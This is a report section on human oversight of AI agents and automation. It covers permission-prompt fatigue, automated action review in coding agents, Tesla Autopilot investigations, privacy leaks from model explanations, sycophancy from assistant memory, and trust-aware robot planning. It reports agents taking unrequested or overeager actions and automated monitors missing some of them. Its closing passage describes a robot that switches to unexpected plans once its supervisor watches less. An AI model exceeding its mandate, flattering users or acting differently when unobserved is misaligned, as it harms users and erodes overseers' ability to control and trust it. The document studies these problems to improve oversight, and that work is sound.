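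Of the 107 developers who answered questions about permission requests in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, while 21% said they approved them by default. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so many do pay more attention when the risk is higher.

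Checking the finished code doesn't fully make up for inattentive approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. So did 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference.

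Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to be enough to make people supervise agents closely either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, and some of the quick approvals may have been reasonable.

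### From prompts to automated review

Many Claude Code users avoided the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The cautious-looking default therefore led many people to choose settings with little or no supervision.

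Anthropic sees signs that as people gain experience with an AI agent, they switch from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. It found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

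That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who no longer approve each step also have to interrupt to make corrections they might previously have made when asked for approval.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows agent actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users can still choose another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

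Anthropic ran the automated check on the same dangerous commands that it had shown the testers. The totals below follow from its published figures.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check blocked 89% of the commands. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. If people were as attentive as these testers, asking them to approve every action would interrupt them often while adding very little protection.

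Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. In an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions at the company, auto mode's check missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

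In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users in its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more *pull requests*, or proposed code changes. This figure too compares people who chose different settings. Enthusiastic users, who would have produced more anyway, may have adopted auto mode first. The figure also doesn't show whether the extra changes were useful.

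Other companies are also introducing automated review. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, give much the same reason for it: people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

More output also means more code to review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. If automated approval increases output, people may spend some of the time it saves checking the results, or they may check them less.

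### Cars that still need a watching driver

Unlike a coding agent, a car at motorway speed can't pause until a person responds. With *partial automation*, the car controls its speed and steering while the driver watches for hazards and takes over when necessary. The driver may go hours without needing to take over, then have only seconds to do it.

Drivers seem to pay less attention as they get used to systems that help steer the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a small study of drivers using a Volvo that kept itself in its lane. After a month, the drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

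The largest investigation of the problem covered Tesla's Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

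| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| Tesla left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 |
| Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to be confident, because it was easy to switch on and took over much of the control, but did too little to keep them attentive. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. At least 13 of the crashes NHTSA identified were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse. This count doesn't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because that would require comparable figures for the distance driven in each case.

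### What a name leads drivers to expect

A product's name can mislead people before they have any experience of it. In a 2019 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for any of the four other system names. Some respondents may have been thinking of Tesla's publicity rather than the word itself, and a survey can't show how they would have driven. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name in its marketing was misleading.

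Changing the name wouldn't remove the confidence that comes from watching a car steer itself well for months, and other marketing can also create false expectations. Tesla's more advanced system is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but the company has promoted it for older people, and those who most need help with driving may be least able to supervise the car and take over from it. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Musk said the system "enables safer mobility" for older people, while Tesla's fine print requires the 93-year-old driver in its advertisement to watch the road.

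### Reminders that drivers can ignore

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders, which create the same conflict as permission prompts. Frequent reminders annoy attentive drivers and reduce the comfort they paid for, but longer gaps between reminders give a distracted driver more time to miss a hazard. A car that monitors the driver with sensors or cameras can issue reminders only when needed, though cameras intrude on the driver's privacy.

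Tesla's 2023 recall shows how convenience can weaken a remedy. That December, Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. It could also suspend a driver's use of automatic steering after repeated inattention, according to the recall notice that Teslarati quotes. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

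In April 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, into whether Tesla's update worked, after crashes in updated cars and the agency's preliminary tests raised concerns. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. An optional remedy gives less protection to drivers who find reminders annoying than to those who welcome them, and the drivers who find them annoying may include many who most need them.

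More recent findings suggest that monitoring can fail even when a system is designed to rely on it. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds in 2024, killing three people, and that neither driver tried to brake.

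The automation didn't brake or steer away either, and the driver monitoring missed glances away from the road, according to CNN (2026). In one of the crashes, the driver was intoxicated and using a phone, so overreliance was not the only cause. The NTSB called for better detection of distraction and stronger federal standards. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

A driver also needs to know when the system is working poorly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns whether Full Self-Driving can detect that poor visibility has impaired it and warn the driver properly. In March 2026, NHTSA moved this investigation to a stage that typically comes before a possible recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).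 A missing warning is especially dangerous for drivers who have learned to wait for one.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. Videos of 43 drivers can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but a system that reliably detected inattention should have stopped most of them from sleeping for long.

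### Fewer decisions that matter more

Permission prompts and driver monitoring both require people to pay constant attention to events that are nearly always harmless. A better design would require attention less often, and when the person's answer is likely to change something. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired to show that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. The model assumes that people tire and isn't a test of real reviewers, but the same logic applies to sepsis alerts, where fewer alarms can help staff find more ill patients if staff respond to a larger share of the alarms. As with forced pauses in chat tools, asking less often helps only if the system asks at the right moments.

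The best experimental evidence on how closely people supervise AI systems that act for them is mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group set rules in advance that allowed, forbade or required permission for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

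| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI reviewer decides when to ask | 10.0 | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Setting rules cut the number of prompts, but people who set them blocked unrequested actions about 20 percentage points less often than people who decided on each action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions when asked, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. Their total time, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower either.

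The AI reviewer cut prompts almost as far as possible without hiding any of the seven unrequested actions from the user, and most of the protection remained. Almost half of those actions still went ahead because people approved them. Some may have seemed helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the group asked to approve every action allowed. Yan's session was too short to produce the fatigue that comes from hundreds of prompts.

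People in Yan's experiment blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, and unrequested actions were common enough to keep people alert. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the difference in blocking suggests that companies should make prompts more informative as well as less frequent.

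Coding agents can naturally ask users for a decision at the planning stage. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. People can often spot the first two problems in a plan, before the agent starts work. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool that sets out the agent's assumptions, main decisions and tests of success for the user to review before authorising the plan.

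A plan can't list every command, and the agent may later depart from it. Wu and colleagues' respondents also wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). A sensible arrangement would therefore combine approval of the plan, automated review of routine actions, and a clear question to the user before the few actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's figures and Yan's experiment each support parts of this arrangement, but neither is a test of the whole arrangement.

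Carmakers can also make some decisions in advance. The 145 Autopilot crashes on slippery roads happened in conditions where Tesla advised against using the system. If the car refused to turn Autopilot on in those conditions, the driver wouldn't have to remember the advice, but she also couldn't use the system whenever the car classified the road as too slippery. No such rule could replace watching the road in the 211 crashes that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe. To prevent those, a carmaker has to keep the driver's attention on the road, which makes the system somewhat less convenient, or build a car that can handle the hazard without her.

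## When does privacy conflict with well-founded trust?

Privacy can conflict with well-founded trust when the methods that help people trust a system appropriately use or reveal personal data. A carmaker that uses a camera to keep drivers' attention on the road has to film their faces. Explaining a model's decisions can reveal whose records its developers trained it on, and an assistant that remembers its users has to keep information about them.

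### How an explanation can expose someone in the training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare cancer and lets outside doctors use it. Anyone who discovers that Anna's record was in the training data learns that she had the cancer. In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to tell whether the model was trained on it. This is possible because models tend to be more confident, and more often right, about records they were trained on.

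Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that explanations can reveal this difference. They mainly studied explanations that give each input, such as a patient's age, a number showing how much a small change in it would affect the prediction. Training pushes the model's decision boundary, where its answer switches from one label to another, away from the training records. Small changes to those records therefore barely affect the prediction, and the numbers stay close to zero. New records are more often near the boundary, where a small change can switch the answer, so some of their numbers are large.

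An attacker can measure this spread by adding up the squared differences between each number and their mean:

Var(*φ*) = Σ(*φ*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*)²

An explanation of (0.1, −0.1, 0) has a spread of 0.02, and one of (2, −1, −1) has a spread of 6. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would guess that only the record with the first explanation was in the training data. To choose a threshold, he can train a similar model on similar data, because he knows which records he trained that model on.

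The attack did better than guessing on records of shoppers and of Texas hospital stays. It failed on photographs, because the spread varied too much from one picture to the next, and on two datasets with few inputs. Memorisation helps explain the difference between the hospital datasets. The Texas model was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. A model for diabetic patients, which did not leak, was correct on 64% of its training records and 61% of new ones.

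An explanation may also reveal little that the model's other outputs don't. When Shokri and colleagues combined explanations with predictions, the attack did no better than when it used only the more revealing of the two. Removing explanations may therefore protect nobody if the service still shows detailed confidence scores. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that many also change other parts of the attack, which makes it hard to tell how much the explanation contributed. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

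Some systems explain a decision by showing the training records that most influenced it, which directly exposes the people in those records. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of some datasets by requesting many such explanations. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

Explanations can also expose the person who receives them. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, the attacker submits his own data to learn how inputs relate to explanations. He then obtains another customer's explanation and infers her data from it, even if the developers never trained the model on that data. Someone who posts online the explanation for her rejected loan application could reveal her income this way.

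### Can a less detailed explanation protect people?

Many explanations of AI decisions don't help people catch errors, so a company that provides them may expose personal data for little benefit. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that ordinary users struggle to understand explanations that give each input a score. Removing some of the detail could therefore improve privacy without making the explanations less useful to them.

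*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that classify images, using 15 explanation methods. It measured what share of the training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 1 in 1,000 other images. Guessing would identify 0.1%. With SHAP, a popular method that scores each part of a picture, the attacker identified 5% to 29%, depending on the dataset.

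To reduce the leaks, they limited extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. For methods with adjustable settings, they also searched for safer settings. For example, SHAP leaked less when they divided a picture into fewer, larger segments. They report that these changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average.

However, "usefulness" here means stability, or how little an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for every picture would be perfectly stable but tell people nothing. Adding noise even improved the stability score for some methods. Ben Hmida and colleagues didn't test whether people could still use the altered explanations to spot the model's mistakes, so the finding of a negligible loss doesn't show that they still support well-founded trust.

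The original leak may also be smaller than it seems. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the successful attack on non-members from a different distribution than the members, so it may partly have learned to distinguish two kinds of picture. When they drew both from the same distribution on one dataset, the attack identified at most 0.52% of training images with any of the seven methods tested. Oksuz and colleagues warn that an attacker may also get around the defences by requesting several noisy explanations and combining them, or by deriving an explanation from the model's answers.

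### Differential privacy and its cost

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person's data, whatever attack they use. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that only one contains Anna's record. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr(result in *S* with Anna) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(result in *S* without Anna)

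and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. At ε = 0.1, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so her data can change the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A result with a 20% probability without her record could have a probability of at most 22.1% with it. An attacker who began with even odds that her record was in the training data could become at most 52.5% sure.

Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the model during training and adding random noise. Practical versions allow a very small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. The noise makes both personal details and real patterns harder for the model to learn. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, measured the effect on two models. One used brain signals to tell whether a person's eyes were open, and the other used Wi-Fi signals to tell which building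 a person was in. The second column below follows from the definition if δ is ignored.

| ε | How sure an attacker starting from even odds could become | Accuracy on eyes | Accuracy on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | No limit | 96% | 100% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88% | 81% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 40% |

ε = 1 gives a much weaker privacy guarantee than ε = 0.1, yet it still made the building model wrong more often than right. At ε = 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, though the noise may still defeat real attacks. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' tests, training with ε = 8 reduced the share of images an attacker could identify through SHAP from 5% to zero on one dataset, but lowered the model's performance by 10%. A company that adds this protection to an existing product should tell users about any loss of accuracy,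 because those used to the old version would otherwise trust the new one too much.

The quality of explanations suffered less than accuracy. Ezzeddine and colleagues used *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. Differential privacy left the size of the necessary changes about the same and only mildly affected the number of inputs that had to change. The researchers didn't test whether people found the explanations useful.

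Ezzeddine and colleagues also conclude that counterfactual explanations can greatly weaken the protection. On the eye data at ε = 3, access to these explanations raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%. But each record has only two possible answers, so an attacker with 27% accuracy could reach 73% by reversing every guess. The real improvement here may be closer to 6 percentage points than 52.

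Explanations could add to the leak because the explanation software used the original training data. Oksuz and colleagues say the guarantee extends to explanations computed only from the protected model. It does not automatically cover other private data the software uses, and it does not protect customers if someone gains unauthorized access to their explanations.

### When an assistant remembers its user

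ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can remember details from earlier conversations. Assistants increasingly store these details as short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian", and add them to the text the model reads in later conversations (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PersistBench*). This saves users from repeating themselves and helps the assistant tailor its suggestions, but it can also make the assistant agree with users too much.

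*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) provides the most realistic evidence. For two weeks, 38 US college students took their ordinary questions to a chatbot, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a short profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten everyday conflicts. Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that person was at fault in any way.

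| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information about the user | Change with the conversations (percentage points) | Change with the profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain some of the difference. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that a model can have information about its user without becoming more sycophantic.

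Another possible reason is that a summary can leave out things that matter. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question later. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without any history adopted the user's mistaken view when given the history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it saw the whole conversation. When it used a commercial memory system instead, it did so 18.1% of the time with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% with the whole conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems.

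Bensal and colleagues attribute the sycophancy mainly to the step that extracts memories, because it can store the user's belief but drop the assistant's correction. Mem0 added the least text on moral questions, an average of 47 tokens (short pieces of text), yet made GPT-5.2 the most sycophantic. Storing less is usually better for privacy, but here the missing context made the answers worse. Among other fixes, they propose including the assistant's side of the conversation when creating memories. This needn't reveal much more about the user. For example, the note "the user thought antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant explained why they don't" adds only a fact about what the assistant said.

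Memory can spread correct beliefs in the same way. When the user had been right and the model wrong, stored memories led the model to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and about 40% of the time on science questions. A memory system that ignored users' beliefs would lose this benefit.

The effect also depends on whether the stored details fit the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) gave 14 models messages from invented users, written to invite unwarranted agreement. Putting a matching profile just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while another user's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These figures measure how easily a profile can sway a model, not how often this happens in everyday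 use.

Personalisation doesn't always make a model adopt the user's view. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), seven of nine models used more validating language about personal conflicts when given information about the user, but did not consistently become more accepting of the user's framing of the problem. Some of the change may therefore be warmth rather than sycophancy.

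An assistant can also bring up memories where they don't belong, such as details of a user's education in an answer about her health. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 such cases, and the median model failed 53% of them. They had selected cases that made other models fail, so the everyday rate is probably much lower. GPT-5.2 misused memories least often, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using them when they were relevant. A company that tested only for misuse could end up with an assistant that doesn't use memories when its users want it to.

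### Letting users see and edit memories

By late 2025, ChatGPT users could view and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that did not use or create memories. Deleting a saved memory did not delete the conversation it came from, so removing a detail completely meant deleting both. Claude offered "incognito" chats and an editable summary of what it remembered.

These controls are better suited to protecting privacy than to preventing sycophancy. A user who sees "has depression" in the list knows whether she wants the assistant to keep it. But if the list contains a mistaken belief, she probably still holds it and has no reason to remove it. If she changes her mind, correcting the memory could help a lot. Bensal and colleagues found that Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when users accepted the assistant's correction during the original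 conversation. They did not test editing stored memories afterwards, and if people check the list as rarely as they open cited sources, few would correct it.

A user who wants to find out what the company knows about her needs a list of the stored memories, because the assistant's own answers could mislead her. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model will confirm a memory that isn't in its store.

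Software could also decide when to use a memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest omitting profiles, or summarising them differently, when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. The assistant would then need to recognise such questions without ignoring facts that matter. A question about a drug dose needs a factual answer, but that answer may depend on a remembered kidney condition. The software would therefore have to separate facts about the user from her opinions. If it showed which memories it used, she could catch some of its mistakes.

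### Systems that watch their users

A system that slows down only the people who rely on it too much has to identify them, for instance by recording which bad recommendations they follow. A workplace tool that did this would build a record of each employee's judgement, which an employer could use to decide whom to promote. Employees who knew this might use the tool differently, which would make the record a poorer guide to when they needed help.

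Ordinary conversations can reveal more than people intend. Jain and colleagues asked two models to infer students' political views from two weeks of their everyday questions. GPT 4.1 Mini produced a somewhat accurate description for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. An assistant that studies a user's conversations to judge her trust in it could also learn about her politics.

Driver-facing cameras typically track the driver's head position, gaze direction and whether the eyes are open. Passengers may also be in view. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which requires new cars to warn distracted drivers, limits what these warning systems may do with the data. They must not record continuously or keep more data than they need. They must process the data within a closed system, delete it immediately afterwards and not make it available to third parties.

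Deleting recordings immediately protects drivers' privacy but makes the monitoring harder to check. The investigation of the BlueCruise crashes found that Ford's system had missed glances away from the road, which nobody could establish without some record of where the driver was looking. A carmaker could instead test the cameras on paid volunteers who agree to let it keep the recordings. This would show how well the system works in general, but not what went wrong in a particular crash.

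Processing data on the device keeps images or conversations off the company's servers, where employees or hackers could see them. But the device still collects data about the user, and she has to rely on the company's account of what leaves it unless someone independent can inspect the software. A phone may also have to run a smaller, less accurate model than a data centre would. Storing a user's profile on her phone wouldn't make an assistant less sycophantic, because the profile can sway the model just as much as it would from a server.

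### Can a privacy promise make answers seem more accurate?

*Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reviews 329 papers on trust in AI, 20 of which deal with privacy, and lists surveillance among the causes of distrust. The number of papers shows that researchers take the connection between privacy and trust seriously, but it does not measure how strongly privacy concerns affect what people do.

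A privacy promise could plausibly make people trust an assistant's answers too much. Like a friendly tone, "we never share your conversations" may suggest good intentions, and people may infer that the advice is sound. But a company can keep conversations private while its assistant recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. The experiments on friendly chatbots didn't test privacy promises, so they support this idea only indirectly.

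Someone who reveals more after reading a privacy promise may also have good reason to trust the assistant's answer more. A patient worried about who will read her questions might not mention that she takes blood thinners, and the assistant could then recommend a painkiller that is dangerous for her. If a privacy promise persuades her to mention them, the answer becomes more reliable.

An experiment could separate these effects by showing everyone the same answers, half of them wrong, and giving only some people a privacy promise. Because the answers are fixed, nobody can improve them by revealing more. If the people given the promise accepted more of the wrong answers than the others did, that would suggest the promise increased overreliance. A second experiment could let people write their own questions and measure whether the promise led them to include more relevant details and get better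 answers.

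## How can the balance between trust and other goals be chosen?

After testing how several designs affect trust, speed and privacy, a company can discard any design that another beats on every goal. It can also rank the designs by a weighted sum of their scores, or set a minimum standard for one goal and choose among the designs that meet it.

### Three ways to choose a design

In this invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and people check them using one of three designs.

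| Design | Minutes per case | Errors caught | Total minutes | Errors missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 100 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 45% | 200 | 5.5 |
| C | 3 | 40% | 300 | 6 |

Design B catches more errors than C and takes less time, so there is no reason to use C if only time and errors matter. Decision theorists say that B *dominates* C. Discarding dominated designs is a good first step because nobody has to decide how bad an error is, but it requires a complete list of goals. If B sends documents to an outside server and C keeps them on the user's computer, C is better for privacy, so B no longer dominates it. The measurements also have to be reliable. In a test with 40 wrong answers, B would catch 18 and C 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

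The choice between A and B depends on how much a missed error matters. A weighted sum puts both goals in the same unit. If a missed error is as bad as losing *v* minutes, then

total cost = minutes spent + *v* × errors missed

If each error adds *v* minutes, the total time in minutes is 100 + 8*v* for A and 200 + 5.5*v* for B. B takes 100 more minutes before errors are counted but catches 2.5 more errors, so it is better when each error adds more than 40 minutes. At 30 minutes per error, the total is 340 for A and 365 for B. At 60 minutes, the totals are 580 and 530. The threshold for accepting a single answer balances effort against mistakes in much the same way.

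This formula doesn't count right answers that people reject. Suppose B also makes people reject two more right answers than A does, and each rejection does as much harm as a missed error. B's advantage then shrinks from 2.5 errors to 0.5, and B would be worthwhile only if preventing a missed error were worth more than 200 minutes. Making people think first may have had this side effect in the meal-planning experiment.

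A company that uses a weighted sum has to state how much weight it gives to errors, so other people can challenge the figure. But the people who choose the weights often don't suffer from the errors themselves. A hospital manager sees the cost of nurses' time every month but may never hear about a particular missed diagnosis. A company that profits when users come back may give their approval too much weight. A weighted sum also allows a large enough saving in time to outweigh any number of errors.

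A minimum standard rules that out. If the company requires people to catch at least 40% of errors and then picks the fastest design that qualifies, it will choose B. If it requires 50%, no design passes, and it has to build a better one or stop using the AI for this task. The drawback is that a small difference near the limit can outweigh a large difference in speed. The company would reject a design that lets people catch 39% of errors in ten seconds a case, but accept one that lets them catch 40% in ten minutes a case.

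The two methods can give different results even for good designs. Suppose design D catches 30% of errors at 1.6 minutes a case. Neither A nor B dominates it, but D will never have the best weighted sum, because it scores better than A only if catching an error is worth more than 60 minutes, and better than B only if catching one is worth less than about 27. Using B for 60 of every 100 cases and A for the other 40 would take the same 160 minutes as D and catch 3.5 errors instead of 3.

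But people may not behave the same way when a company mixes designs. In the prescribing experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who got a random mix of immediate and delayed advice became less careful with the immediate advice. If mixing has that effect here, a company with a limit of 1.75 minutes a case may do best with D.

### A robot that plans around trust

A company usually chooses one balance for all its users. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can adjust the balance during a task. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object, but the team earns nothing if the person steps in.

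| Object | Points if the robot succeeds | Points if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 |

The robot can't observe trust directly, so it treats trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and assigns a probability to each value. It updates these probabilities after seeing what the person does, then chooses the action with the highest expected score over the rest of the task. Engineers call this kind of model a *partially observable Markov decision process*.

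To plan ahead, the robot needs to predict how trust will change. In the model, the average new level of trust is *α* × old trust + *β*, with different values of *α* and *β* for each outcome, such as picking up a bottle or dropping the glass. The robot also needs to predict what the person will do. More trust gives the person a stronger belief *b*, between 0 and 1, that the robot will succeed. The expected score from letting it continue is

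*u* = *b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure

and the person lets it continue with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>).

For the glass, *u* = 12*b* − 9. Someone who is 60% sure that the robot will succeed lets it continue about 14% of the time, and someone who is 90% sure does so about 86% of the time. For a bottle, *u* = *b*, which is never negative, so even a sceptic will let the robot continue at least half the time. A robot that starts with the bottles can therefore build trust before it reaches for the glass.

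Chen and colleagues estimated the model from the choices of 222 people online. The model fitted the data only slightly better than one in which people's belief in the robot never changed, and it had more adjustable parameters, which make a closer fit easier to achieve.

Two experiments compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most points. In the online experiment, which had 201 participants, people working with the trust-aware robot stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. In the laboratory experiment, which had 20 participants and a real robot, people working with the trust-aware robot stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

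These results show that the order of the tasks matters, but they are weaker evidence that modelling trust helps. The change in average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early success with the glass raised trust enough to offset the extra interventions. They didn't test a simple robot that always starts with the easiest object, which might have done just as well. The robot also succeeded every time it tried, so stepping in was always a mistake. The experiments can't show whether people would have stepped in when the robot needed help.

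### Acting as expected first and efficiently later

People may also stop a robot because it does the right thing in an unfamiliar way. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot whose supervisor has an outdated map. The robot can take the route the supervisor expects or a more efficient one that looks wrong on the supervisor's map. It starts with the expected route and switches to the more efficient one when the supervisor trusts it enough to watch less often.

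The model has four levels of trust. At level *i*, the supervisor watches with probability *ω*(*i*). If the robot acts exactly as expected, trust rises one level, up to the maximum. If it doesn't, trust changes as follows, where *P* is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the robot's plan is closer to what the supervisor expected.

| Change in trust after an unexpected plan | Probability |
|---|---|
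| Rises one level | 1 − *ω*(*i*) |
| Stays the same | *ω*(*i*) × *P* |
| Falls one level | *ω*(*i*) × (1 − *P*) |

At the top level, trust can't rise, so the first two probabilities combine. Trust can therefore grow because nobody was watching. The supervisor learns that the robot finished the job but not that it did so in a surprising way.

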